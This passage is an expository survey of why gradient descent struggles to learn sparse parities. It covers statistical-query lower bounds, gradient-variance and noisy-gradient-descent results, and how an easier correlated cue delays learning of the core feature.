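# Lower bounds on learning high-degree features by gradient descent, and the effect of an easier correlated cue

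## Parities, easy cues and what gradient descent sees

Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. Each step computes how the average error would change if each weight moved a little, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error. For some families of target functions, this gradient gives almost no information about the target, because it is nearly the same whichever function in the family is the true one. Training then makes almost no progress for a long time before it succeeds, if it succeeds at all. The standard example is the sparse parity, a product of a few input coordinates that each equal +1 or −1. For several kinds of gradient method, theorists have proved lower bounds on the effort needed to learn a parity of k out of n coordinates, and these bounds grow roughly as n^k.

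Training data often also contains an easier feature that predicts the label. For instance, the background of a photograph may predict the object in it, so a network can label most pictures correctly without using the object itself. The *core feature* is the hard function that determines the label on every example, and the *cue* is the easier function that agrees with the label on most examples. Once a network has learned the cue, it makes few errors, so learning the core feature can reduce the error by less.

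### Parities and correlation

Let an input x consist of n coordinates x₁, …, xₙ, each +1 or −1, and let S be a set of k of them. The parity of S, written χ_S(x), is the product of the coordinates in S. It equals +1 when an even number of those coordinates are −1, and −1 otherwise. The parity has degree k, and it is sparse when k is much smaller than n. When k = 2, it is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two coordinates, up to sign. In the learning problem, the inputs are uniformly random, the label y is χ_S(x), and the learner has to find S.

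The correlation of two functions f and g is the average of f(x)g(x) over all 2ⁿ inputs. If both take only the values +1 and −1, this is the share of inputs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree, so a correlation of 0 means agreement half the time, no better than a coin toss. Two different parities always have correlation 0. Three coordinates are enough to check it, here for x₁x₂ and x₁x₃:

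| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁x₂ | x₁x₃ | product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + | + | + |
| + | + | − | + | − | − |
| + | − | + | − | + | − |
| + | − | − | − | − | + |
| − | + | + | − | − | + |
| − | + | − | − | + | − |
| − | − | + | + | − | − |
| − | − | − | + | + | + |

The last column has four pluses and four minuses, so its average is zero. It equals x₂x₃, because the shared factor x₁ appears twice and x₁² = 1. Shared factors cancel in the same way for any two parities, so their product is the parity of the coordinates that lie in exactly one of the two sets, and its average is zero unless the sets are identical (*Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, 2026, appendix).

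A partly correct guess at S therefore predicts the label no better than a completely wrong one. If S has ten coordinates and a learner guesses nine of them right and one wrong, the guessed parity matches the label on exactly half of all inputs, as it would if all ten were wrong. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, describe all the wrong sets of size k as indistinguishable to a learner that relies on correlations. By contrast, when the label is the majority vote of three coordinates, any one of them agrees with the label on three quarters of the inputs, so a learner can find the relevant coordinates one at a time.

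Every real-valued function on these inputs can be written as a weighted sum of parities in exactly one way. The workshop notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) call this theorem the Fourier expansion. The weight on χ_S is called the Fourier coefficient at S and equals the function's correlation with χ_S. The function's degree is the size of the largest set S with a nonzero coefficient.

### Few examples, many candidates

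Parities are hard to learn even though a small number of examples is enough to identify the set S. For n = 100 and k = 10, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ possible sets. Each wrong set matches a random example with probability one half, so every new example eliminates about half of the wrong sets that remain. After 44 examples, the expected number of wrong sets left is about one, and after 64 it is about one in a million. In general, about k log n examples suffice, but the number of candidate sets grows as n^k for fixed k, and a learner that can only test candidates one by one may have to try nearly all of them.

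When the labels are noiseless, Gaussian elimination finds S much faster, without using correlations. If we write 0 for +1 and 1 for −1, the parity becomes a sum modulo 2, and each example becomes a linear equation in n unknowns, where the i-th unknown is 1 if coordinate i belongs to S. Solving these equations by Gaussian elimination takes about n examples and roughly n³ steps, regardless of k.

Elimination fails when labels are noisy, because it adds equations together and the errors accumulate. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2000) show in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* that if each label is wrong with probability 1/4, a sum of s labels is wrong with probability 1/2 − (1/2)^(s+1), which is already 49.95% at s = 10. Researchers believe that learning a sparse parity from noisy labels takes n^Ω(k) time, meaning that the exponent grows at least in proportion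 to k, even when the noise is very slight. Barak and colleagues credit the first explicit conjecture to Alekhnovich in 2003, and several cryptographic schemes depend on it.

It remains a conjecture, but much effort has failed to refute it. Trying every set takes about (n/k)^k steps. The best known algorithms for a constant noise rate take about (n/k)^(0.8k), according to Chen, Shu and Zhou (2024) in *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise*, so the exponent is smaller but still grows with k. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) lists as unresolved whether any polynomial-time algorithm can handle noisy k-sparse parities when k grows with n, however slowly. Even without noise, elimination uses far more examples than the k log n that are enough to identify S. Chen and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for k = log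 n when the number of noiseless examples is much smaller than n.

Gradient descent works with averages over examples rather than solving linear equations modulo 2. When those averages are only approximate, it faces much the same difficulty as a learner with noisy labels, even if every label is correct. Algorithms that use only approximate averages need n^Ω(k) of them to find a sparse parity. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, caution that the formal link between this result and ordinary training is tenuous, although experiments also show that parities are hard for standard networks to learn.

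### The network and its gradient

Most of the theory concerns a two-layer ReLU network. Its first layer contains p neurons. Neuron j computes a weighted sum wⱼ·x + bⱼ and outputs it if it is positive and zero if it is not; this cut-off is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The second layer adds the results up with weights aⱼ:

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

The sign of f(x) is the predicted label. A loss function scores each prediction, and a common choice is the logistic loss, −2 log(1/(1 + e^(−y·f(x)))), which is small when f(x) has the right sign and a large magnitude. The factor 2 is there for convenience, so that the slope of the loss with respect to f is −y when f(x) = 0.

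The population loss is the average loss over the whole data distribution, and the *population gradient* is the list of its slopes with respect to each weight. People training a network don't have access to this gradient, so they estimate it with the *minibatch gradient*, which averages the slopes over B examples drawn at random. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of this estimate from the weights. In the online setting, which most of the theory assumes, each step uses fresh examples, so T steps use B × T examples.

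A small calculation makes clear what the gradient can contain. Suppose the network outputs zero on every input at the start, which Barak and colleagues arrange by pairing each neuron with a twin whose second-layer weight has the opposite sign. The population gradient for the weight from coordinate i to neuron j is then

−aⱼ · average of [ y · xᵢ · gⱼ(x) ]

where gⱼ(x) is 1 if neuron j is active on x and 0 if it is not. Now let n = 5 and y = x₁x₂, and take a neuron with a = 1, all five first-layer weights equal to 1 and no bias, so that it is active whenever most coordinates are +1. For coordinates 1 and 2 the gradient comes to −3/16. For coordinates 3, 4 and 5 it is +1/16. A descent step therefore raises the weights on the two relevant coordinates and lowers the other three. Neither x₁ nor x₂ correlates with the label by itself. The correlation arises because the neuron's cut-off mixes the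 coordinates.

For a parity label, each of these entries is, up to a factor, a Fourier coefficient of the function gⱼ. If i belongs to S, multiplying y by xᵢ cancels xᵢ and leaves a parity of degree k − 1; otherwise it gives a parity of degree k + 1. The differences between the entries of the population gradient therefore contain information about S from the start of training. The *gradient signal* is the part of the population gradient that depends on which core feature is the true one. High-degree parities are hard for gradient descent to learn because this signal is small.

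The size of the gradient signal matters because a minibatch gradient is a noisy estimate. In the example with five coordinates, a single training example contributes −1, 0 or +1 to each entry, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The true value is 3/16, so one example is nearly useless. Averaging a hundred examples reduces the error to about 0.07, and the relevant coordinates begin to stand out. Detecting a signal of size s takes on the order of 1/s² examples, so a signal ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many. Barzilai and Shamir describe the landscape in such failures as "too flat". SGD fails when the random part of each step outweighs the systematic part and the weights move almost as in a random walk, even if it never gets trapped in a bad solution.

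### Adding an easy cue

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) designed a data distribution that adds a cue to this problem. Some coordinates determine the core feature, others determine the cue, and the rest are irrelevant. Both functions take the values +1 and −1 equally often on uniform inputs, and both are typically parities, with the cue having the lower degree. With probability λ, called the *cue agreement*, an example is drawn uniformly from the inputs on which the cue and core feature agree; otherwise, it is drawn uniformly from those on which they disagree. The label always equals the core feature.

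At λ = 0.5 the inputs are uniform and the cue is useless. At λ = 1 the cue never fails, and nothing in the data distinguishes it from the core feature. A convenient rescaling is the *cue correlation* ρ = 2λ − 1, the average product of cue and label, which runs from 0 to 1 over the same range. On uniform inputs cue and core feature agree exactly half the time, so giving the agreeing half a total probability of λ multiplies the weight of each input in it by 2λ = 1 + ρ. Each disagreeing input gets the factor 2(1 − λ) = 1 − ρ. One formula covers both cases:

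probability of x = 2⁻ⁿ · (1 + ρ · cue(x) · core(x))

The smallest interesting case has three coordinates. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study the label −x₁x₂ with the single coordinate x₃ as cue. (They write λ for the share of examples on which the cue *fails*, so their 0.1 is 0.9 here.) With λ = 0.9, and so ρ = 0.8, the eight input patterns have these probabilities:

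| x₁, x₂ | label | probability with x₃ = + | probability with x₃ = − |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | − | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| +, − | + | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| −, + | + | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| −, − | − | 0.025 | 0.225 |

Every entry would be 0.125 under the uniform distribution, and the formula multiplies that by 1.8 or 0.2. A model that just outputs x₃ is right on 90% of the data. It scores 100% on the *majority group*, the examples where cue and label agree, and 0% on the *minority group*, where they disagree. The only evidence that x₃ is the wrong rule comes from the minority group, which is about 100 examples in every thousand.

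Qiu and colleagues prove that after the reweighting, the core coordinates taken by themselves are still uniformly distributed, and so are the cue coordinates. They also compute the correlation of every parity with the label. When the core feature and the cue are themselves parities, this correlation is 1 for the core set, ρ for the cue set and 0 for every other set. Guessing only part of the core set therefore still doesn't help a learner, and the cue is the only new signal it can find.

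The cue also hides little information. In the earlier example with 100 coordinates and a core feature of degree 10, 64 examples ruled out almost all wrong candidates. The chance that a cue at λ = 0.9 never fails in 64 examples is 0.9⁶⁴, about one in a thousand, so the cue would make little difference to a learner with unlimited computing time. Yet Qiu and colleagues found that networks trained by SGD learn the core feature more slowly when such a cue is present, so the slowdown must come from the training process.

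The first quantity to explain is the time gradient descent needs to learn the core feature at λ = 0.5, as a function of n and k. The second is the *delay*, the extra training time or data it needs when λ is higher, as a function of λ and how easy the cue is.

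## Statistical-query lower bounds for parities

The n^Ω(k) lower bound for learners that rely on approximate averages comes from the statistical query model. Kearns (1998) introduced this model in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* to solve a different problem, making learning algorithms work when some labels are wrong. Researchers had found noise-tolerant algorithms for only a few problems, and they had no general method for converting an algorithm that needs clean labels. Kearns studied learners that receive only averages because a single wrong label can mislead a learner that reasons from individual examples but hardly changes an average over thousands of them.

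### Queries and tolerance

In this model, the learner never sees an example. It chooses a function q(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and requests the average of q over the data distribution. This request is a *statistical query* (SQ). An idealised source of answers, which theorists call an oracle, returns a number v that satisfies

|v − average of q(x, y)| ≤ τ

where the *tolerance* τ is the error that the learner accepts. The definition places no other condition on v, so the errors need not be random, and repeating a query need not average them out. Kearns used yes-or-no properties of examples, and the definition in *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) uses functions with values between 0 and 1, but these choices only rescale the tolerance.

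A learner with real data can answer its own queries by averaging q over m examples. As with minibatch gradients, a tolerance of τ takes about 1/τ² examples, or 100 for τ = 0.1 and 10,000 for τ = 0.01. The learner can use the same examples for many queries. If it fixes T queries in advance, (2/τ²) · ln(2T/δ) examples are enough to answer all of them within τ, except with probability at most δ. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent bounded quantities is likely to be from its expected value. Kearns counts a learner as efficient only if both the number of queries and 1/τ grow at most polynomially with n. Without the condition on τ, a learner could request averages too precise to estimate from any realistic dataset.

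Averages also make label noise easy to correct. Suppose the learner wants the average of y · h(x) for some function h, and noise flips each label with probability η. The average over noisy examples is then 1 − 2η times the clean one. At η = 1/4 it is half as large, so the learner doubles its estimate. This also doubles the error, so the learner needs four times as many examples to compensate. Kearns proved that any class of functions that is efficiently learnable from statistical queries is also efficiently learnable from noisy labels, at any noise rate below 1/2. He then showed that statistical queries suffice for practically every class that researchers knew how to learn efficiently. The notable exception was parities, for which the known method was Gaussian elimination.

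### General and correlational queries

When labels are +1 or −1, every statistical query reduces to a correlation. For a given input x, the function q(x, y) has only two possible values, one for each label, so we can write it as

q(x, y) = a(x) + y · b(x)

where a(x) is half the sum of the two values and b(x) is half their difference. The average of a(x) doesn't depend on the labels. A learner that knows the input distribution can calculate it without the oracle, and the only new information is the average of y · b(x), the correlation between the label and b.

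For example, let q be 1 when x₁ and the label are both +1, and 0 otherwise. Then a(x) and b(x) both equal (1 + x₁)/4. On uniform inputs, the average of q is 1/4 plus a quarter of the average label plus a quarter of the correlation between the label and x₁. The average label and this correlation are both zero for every parity of degree 2 or more, so the exact answer is 1/4 for all of them.

A query for the average of y · h(x) is a *correlational* query, a restriction that Bshouty and Feldman introduced in 2002. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) presents their result in a slightly different form, in which two correlational queries and two queries that ignore the target can replace any statistical query. The equivalence requires a known input distribution. Reyzin cites Feldman's 2011 proof that halfspaces, which label an input by which side of a plane it lies on,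 can be learned from general queries but not from correlational ones when the learner must handle every possible distribution. The split into a(x) and b(x) also requires two-valued labels. With real-valued labels, a learner could request the average of y² · h(x), which is not a correlation with the label.

Neither exception affects the standard parity problem, where the inputs are uniform and the labels are ±1. The population gradient calculated earlier for a network with zero output also consists of averages of the label times a function of the input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats noisy gradient descent as a correlational query method.

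### Counting the parities a query can detect

Let the label be χ_S(x) for an unknown set S of k coordinates. After the split, a query measures the average of χ_S(x) · b(x), where b(x) lies between −1 and 1. This average is the Fourier coefficient b̂(S). The lower bound depends on how many sets S can have a large coefficient for the same b.

To find out, write b as its weighted sum of parities, square it and take the average. The result is a sum over pairs of sets, in which each pair contributes b̂(S) · b̂(S′) times the correlation of χ_S and χ_S′. That correlation is zero unless the two sets are identical, so only the squares remain:

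sum over all S of b̂(S)² = average of b(x)² ≤ 1

This equation is Parseval's identity. For example, the majority vote of three coordinates equals (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2. Its correlation is 1/2 with each of x₁, x₂ and x₃, −1/2 with x₁x₂x₃, and zero with every other parity, so the squares of its correlations add up to 1.

Suppose b has a correlation greater than τ in absolute value with each of r different parities. The squares of these correlations add up to more than r · τ², and their total cannot exceed 1, so r is less than 1/τ². At τ = 0.01, no query can detect more than 10,000 parities.

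The last step is to choose the oracle's answers. *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis* (Blum, Furst and colleagues, 1994) analyses an oracle that gives the same answer whichever function is the target. In the parity problem, this answer is the average of a(x), which would be exact if the label were uncorrelated with b. The answer is within the tolerance for every set S except those whose coefficients exceed τ. There are fewer than 1/τ² such sets, and they are the only candidates the answer eliminates. Adapting later queries to earlier answers doesn't help, because the learner could have calculated every answer itself.

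There are C(n, k) candidate sets, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k coordinates out of n. After T queries, fewer than T/τ² of them have dropped out. While two or more remain, the learner cannot know which is correct, so a learner that always finds S needs

T ≥ τ² · (C(n, k) − 1)

queries. With n^k in place of C(n, k), Barak and colleagues state the same bound as T/τ² ≥ Ω(n^k).

A learner that only has to predict the label does little better. Its final predictor h also takes values of ±1, so by Parseval's identity h has a correlation above 0.1 with fewer than 100 parities. If 100 or more candidates remain, at least one of them has a correlation of at most 0.1 with h. If that one is the true parity, h is right on at most 55% of inputs.

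Kearns's original proof considers a parity drawn at random from all 2ⁿ. He showed that the average of any yes-or-no query then has a variance of at most 1/2^(n+2), so for n = 50 the standard deviation is at most about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. For sparse parities, Parseval's identity similarly bounds the squared correlation of a query, averaged over all the candidate sets, by 1/C(n, k). With n = 50 and k = 10, the typical correlation is therefore at most about 10⁻⁵, a thousand times smaller than a tolerance of 0.01. These bounds rest on no unproven assumption, whereas the hardness of noisy sparse parities for every algorithm is only a conjecture.

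### Degree and precision

The following table gives the minimum number of queries for n = 50, rounded.

| Degree k | Candidate sets | Queries at τ = 0.1 | Queries at τ = 0.01 | Queries at τ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19,600 | 196 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 6 | 15,890,700 | 159,000 | 1,600 | 16 |
| 10 | 1.03 × 10¹⁰ | 103 million | 1.03 million | 10,300 |
| Examples for one query | | about 100 | about 10,000 | about 1,000,000 |

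Degree has by far the largest effect on the bound. At any fixed tolerance, the bound is about 800 times larger for k = 6 than for k = 3, and about 650 times larger for k = 10 than for k = 6. Adding irrelevant coordinates also has a larger effect at higher degrees. Increasing n from 50 to 100 multiplies the number of candidates by about 8 at degree 3, 75 at degree 6 and 1,700 at degree 10.

Making τ ten times smaller divides the bound on the number of queries by 100 but multiplies the examples needed per query by 100. If each query uses fresh examples, the total stays at about C(n, k), or about ten billion examples for n = 50 and k = 10. At degree 3 and τ = 0.01, the bound is only about two queries, so it excludes almost nothing. Finding S may still take more than two queries, but this argument can't show that.

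When answers are coarse, the lower bound is close to the number of queries the simplest method needs. That method requests the label's correlation with each candidate parity in turn. The correct parity has correlation 1 and the others have correlation 0, so a tolerance of 0.4 is enough to tell them apart. The method takes at most C(n, k) queries, and the lower bound at τ = 0.4 is 0.16 times that number, or about a sixth.

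Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, come close to the bound with a neural network. They use sign SGD, which moves each weight by a fixed amount in the direction set by the sign of its gradient, or leaves it unchanged if the gradient is too small. They prove that, for fixed k, a two-layer network learns the parity from about n^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors. This is fewer than n^k because each example contributes to the gradients of n weights in each neuron, and they count each contribution as a query, which brings the total to about n^k queries.

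The bound no longer holds when the tolerance is extremely small. Blum and colleagues point out that with zero tolerance and uniform inputs, a learner can find the label of any input by asking whether that input ever occurs with a given label. For a parity, n such queries, one for each coordinate i, reveal S. Each query uses the input with −1 in coordinate i and +1 elsewhere, whose label is −1 exactly when i belongs to S. Each input has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the tolerance would have to be below half that, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ for n = 50.

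### Statistical query dimension

The counting argument uses only the fact that parities are uncorrelated with one another. *Characterizing Statistical Query Learning* (2009) recounts how Blum and colleagues generalised Kearns's argument to other classes of functions. They define the *statistical query dimension* of a class as the largest number d such that the class contains d functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/d³ in size. Reyzin uses a looser threshold of 1/d. The dimension depends on the input distribution. On uniform inputs, it is C(n, k) for parities of degree k and 2ⁿ for all parities.

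Blum and colleagues show that for a class of dimension d ≥ 16, if every query has a tolerance of at least 1/d^(1/3), a learner needs at least d^(1/3)/2 queries to achieve an error below 1/2 − 1/d³, which is barely better than guessing. For n = 50 and k = 10, this comes to about 1,090 queries at a tolerance of 0.00046. The direct count for parities gives about twice as many at the same tolerance, so the general theorem is only slightly weaker in this case. They also prove a converse, that d queries with tolerances of about 1/(3d³) are enough to do slightly better than guessing. The learner measures the target's correlation with each of d nearly uncorrelated functions. At least one of these correlations must be large enough to use, because otherwise the target could be added to the list, and d is the largest possible size of such a list.

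Any class that contains many parities is at least as hard to learn as those parities. A decision tree with n leaves can compute any parity of log₂ n coordinates by reading them one after another. With 1,024 leaves and 1,024 coordinates, such trees include all of the roughly 3 × 10²³ parities of degree 10. Blum and colleagues conclude that no learner can do even slightly better than guessing on polynomial-size decision trees using polynomially many statistical queries of reasonable tolerance. They note that this also applies to ID3, a well-known practical algorithm for building decision trees.

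### Which learners the bound covers

The bound is for the worst-case S, so a learner that happens to test the correct set first can finish after one query. But with n = 50, k = 10 and τ = 0.01, a thousand queries can eliminate at most ten million of the ten billion candidates. So if S is random, there is at least a 99.9% chance that the oracle can answer all thousand queries as if there were no correlation. Blum and colleagues make the same point about learners that choose their queries at random.

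The oracle in the proof chooses its errors to be as unhelpful as possible, but parities are also hard to learn when the errors come from random sampling, at least when every query uses new data. Reyzin describes a version of the model, due to Yang in 2005, in which the oracle draws a fresh sample for each query and reports its actual average. A learner in this version needs a total number of examples at least proportional to the SQ dimension. *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Clique* (2012) pursues similar bounds for an oracle that returns a single bit about each random example.

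If the learner can reuse its data, the number of queries measures computing time rather than the number of examples. For n = 50 and k = 10, Hoeffding's inequality implies that about 350 examples are enough, with 99% probability, for the learner that tests every candidate at a tolerance of 0.4. That learner may still have to calculate ten billion averages.

The bound applies only to learners that obtain their information through approximate averages, so it does not cover Gaussian elimination. A learner can also tolerate noise without using statistical queries. Reyzin gives the example of parities that involve only the first log n · log log n coordinates. There are n^(log log n) of them, more than any polynomial in n, so they cannot be learned efficiently from statistical queries. Yet an algorithm by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman learns them in polynomial time from examples with a constant rate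 of label noise. *On the Efficiency of Noise-Tolerant PAC Algorithms Derived from Statistical Queries* (Jackson, 2001) shows that even for problems that statistical queries can solve, algorithms built on them are not always the most efficient way to handle noise.

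## Lower bounds stated on the gradient itself

The counting argument for statistical queries limits what a learner can learn from approximate averages. A population gradient is a list of averages, so the argument also applies to each step of training. At any setting of the weights, the gradient is nearly the same for almost every parity of a given high degree. If the gradients contain some error, a training run follows nearly the same path whichever of these parities is the target.

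### How much of the gradient depends on the target

Consider a network with output f(x) and r adjustable parameters, trained with the squared loss ½(f(x) − y)². Let gᵢ(x) be the derivative of the output with respect to parameter i. When the label is χ_S(x), entry i of the population gradient is

average of [ f(x) · gᵢ(x) ] − average of [ χ_S(x) · gᵢ(x) ]

The first average doesn't involve S. The second is the gradient signal, and it equals the Fourier coefficient of gᵢ at S. If gᵢ is never larger than 1 in size, it obeys the same limit as a statistical query, so the average squared signal over all sets S of size k is at most 1/C(n, k). The variance of a quantity cannot exceed its average square, which gives

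variance of entry i over the choice of S ≤ 1 / C(n, k)

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, prove the bound in this form.

In the earlier example with five coordinates and k = 2, the gradient for the first weight is −3/16 for the four of the ten possible sets S that contain coordinate 1, and +1/16 for the other six. Its variance across the sets is therefore 0.015, well below the limit of 0.1. For n = 50 and k = 10, the limit is about 10⁻¹⁰. By Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds how often a quantity is far from its average, this gradient then differs from its average by more than 0.001 for at most one set in 10,000.

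Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, had already bounded the gradient as a whole. They draw the target from a set of M functions that have no correlation with one another. If G² is the average squared length of the vector of derivatives gᵢ(x), then

variance of the gradient over the choice of target ≤ G² / M

where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean gradient. The theorem also covers classification losses that depend only on y · f(x) and have a slope of at most 1, because the slope of such a loss splits into a part that ignores the label and a part proportional to it, just as a statistical query does.

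The architecture affects this bound only through G. When each derivative has absolute value at most 1, G² is at most the number of parameters. For n = 50 and k = 10, a network with a million parameters could therefore have a total variance of up to 10⁻⁴. The typical length of the signal would be at most 0.01, spread over a million entries.

In their main experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the set S at random from all 2ⁿ subsets, so it contained half the coordinates on average. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 10n ReLU neurons, wide enough to represent any parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of iterations fell as n grew, and at around n = 30 it was no better than chance after a reasonable training time. With 2³⁰ possible targets, the typical signal in a gradient entry is at most 3 × 10⁻⁵ if the derivative of the network's output with respect to that weight is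 at most 1. These parities were not sparse, so the experiment does not measure how training time grows with n at a fixed degree.

Another experiment built a parity out of images. Each example consisted of k pictures of a straight line, each sloping up or down, and the label was the product of the k slopes, each written as +1 or −1. One network was trained on this label alone for 20,000 iterations, and another for 2,500 iterations with the slope of each line as an additional label. The network without the additional labels learned much more slowly, and for larger k it made no visible progress. Telling whether a line slopes up is easy, but training only on the product of many slopes gives the network very little gradient for learning to do so.

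### From one gradient to a whole training run

A small variance does not by itself prove that training fails, because the entries of an exact population gradient can still reveal S, however little they differ. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) also notes that a suitable algorithm can reconstruct a parity from the loss gradients on a list of random inputs. A proof that training fails must therefore limit the precision of the gradient available to the algorithm.

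Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, proves a lower bound by allowing each gradient to contain any error of length up to ε. Let V be the largest variance of the gradient across targets at any setting of the weights. By Chebyshev's inequality, the true gradient lies within ε of its mean for all but at most a fraction V/ε² of the targets. For the targets within ε, the algorithm can be given the mean instead, which contains no information about which target is the true one. If the algorithm receives the mean at every step, it follows the same path over T steps for all but at most a fraction T · V/ε² of the targets.

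Shamir sets ε to the cube root of V, so each step adds at most a fraction ε of the targets to those that can affect the output. After p/ε steps, these make up at most a fraction p of all targets, and for the rest, the output doesn't depend on the target. When V is extremely small, ε can be smaller than a computer's rounding error, so he considers this model realistic even for someone who tries to compute gradients accurately.

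His targets are periodic functions of a weighted sum of the inputs, such as cos(2π w*·x), where w* is an unknown vector and the inputs are real numbers from a smooth distribution. Parities have a similar form, since χ_S(x) = cos(πN), where N is the number of coordinates in S that equal −1. If w* has length 2r and a random direction, and the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or a mixture of Gaussians, the variance of the gradient shrinks exponentially in the smaller of n and r². This holds for any differentiable model whose derivatives are bounded on average.

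The cause is a nearly flat loss, not bad local minima. Shamir plots the loss of a model of the form cos(2π w·x) in two dimensions. The loss has a maximum at w = 0, global minima at w* and −w*, and no other stationary points, but it is almost flat except near these three. In high dimensions, a random starting point almost always lies on the flat part, far from the solution. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) later extended the hardness of periodic targets from gradient methods to all polynomial-time algorithms, under cryptographic assumptions.

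Sampling noise further complicates such proofs because it moves the weights even where the population gradient is zero. *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* (2020) therefore analyses gradient descent with random noise added to each step. It proves failure for a number of steps proportional to the square of the gradient's precision, divided by the variance and the number of parameters. For parities of unrestricted degree, gradient descent fails unless the error in the gradient is exponentially small or the number of steps is exponentially large.

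### Noisy gradient descent and cross-predictability

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, bound the accuracy of a trained network directly. Each step of their noisy gradient descent averages the gradient over B fresh examples, with any value beyond ±A clipped to that limit. It then subtracts the result, multiplied by the step size η, from the weights and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each weight.

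Their bound depends on the *cross-predictability* (CP) of the possible targets. To calculate it, draw two targets independently, square their correlation, and average over all such draws. Two random parities of degree k are identical with probability 1/C(n, k) and uncorrelated otherwise, so their cross-predictability is 1/C(n, k). The bound also depends on the *junk flow* (JF), which is the total length of the gradient steps, not counting the added noise, when the labels are coin tosses unrelated to the inputs. Abbe and Sandon prove that

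accuracy ≤ 1/2 + (JF/σ) · (1/B + CP)^(1/4)

For parities, the exponent improves from 1/4 to 1/2, and *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023) uses that version.

The proof compares training on the true labels with training on labels set by coin tosses. Gaussian noise of size σ hides any shift in the weights that is much smaller than σ. If using the true labels instead of coin tosses shifts each step by much less than σ, the final weights have nearly the same distribution either way, so the network trained on true labels predicts little better than chance. The junk flow is at most η · T · A · √r for step size η, T steps and r weights, so training for longer, taking larger steps or using a bigger network weakens the limit on accuracy.

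The bound is much weaker for small batches. For n = 50 and k = 10, with the exact population gradient and the exponent 1/2, the last factor is about 10⁻⁵, so the junk flow has to reach about 10,000σ before the limit on accuracy rises to 60%. With batches of 10,000 examples, the factor is 0.01, and a junk flow of 10σ is enough. The bound approaches its full strength only when a batch contains about as many examples as there are candidate sets. With one example per step, it rules out almost nothing, and Abbe and Sandon construct a network that can learn parities this way.

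When the step size, the number of steps, the network size, the cut-off A and 1/σ all grow at most polynomially with n, gradient descent on the full population gradient can learn random parities of degree k only if k stays constant as n grows. For parities of unrestricted degree, exponentially small noise is enough to make gradient descent fail. If the noise variance is at least 2^(−n/10), and the number of steps, the step size and the cut-off are all below 2^(n/10), a network of polynomial size cannot reach an accuracy of 1/2 + 2^(−n/10) once n is large. This noise affects the weights and leaves the labels correct. Gaussian elimination would still work with label errors that small, because it could round them away.

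Abbe and Sandon argue that each of these conditions is necessary. A network of unlimited size could contain a separate section for each possible target. With unlimited time, the weights might drift by chance into a configuration that works. A huge step size or unlimited derivatives would compensate for a tiny signal. Without noise, a designer could start parts of the network exactly at local maxima of the loss, so that even the slightest difference in the gradient would grow over time.

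### Exchanging width, steps and data

Edelman and colleagues use the variance bound to work out which combinations of resources are too small. They count the r parameters of the network, the T training steps, the error τ in each entry of the gradient, and the probability δ that a run succeeds. An adversary may choose the errors, as in the statistical query model. Adding the variances over all parameters and all steps gives at most r · T/C(n, k), and training can use the signal only if some entry exceeds the error. They conclude that if

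r · T / (τ² · δ) ≤ ½ · C(n, k)

then for at least one parity of degree k, the first T steps do not depend on the target, with probability at least 1 − δ over the initial weights.

A batch of B examples gives an error of about 1/√B, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the product r · T · B/δ must exceed about half the number of candidate sets. With 50 inputs, a two-layer network of 100 neurons has 5,200 weights and biases. To learn every parity of degree 10 in at least half of all runs, it needs T · B to exceed about 490,000, or 4,900 steps with batches of 100. For degree 6, the minimum is only about 760, or eight steps with batches of 100, so the bound rules out very little.

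In principle, more of one resource can make up for less of another. For example, testing every parity in turn takes many steps but very few examples. The bound also doesn't rule out learning with a network of about n^(k/2) parameters and n^(k/2) examples. A learner can even test just a few parities at random and accept a high chance of failure.

Edelman and colleagues prove separately that gradient descent can make some of these exchanges, which the inequality doesn't guarantee. In their construction, each neuron starts with s randomly chosen weights equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. A neuron is useful if the s inputs with weight 1 include all k relevant coordinates. Reducing s makes useful neurons rarer, but each receives a larger gradient signal.

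For n = 100 and k = 4, their formulas give the following values:

| Active inputs per neuron | Share of useful neurons | Gradient on a relevant weight | Examples needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 in 1,650 | 0.0065 | about 23,000 |
| 99 | 96 in 100 | 0.0004 | about 5.8 million |

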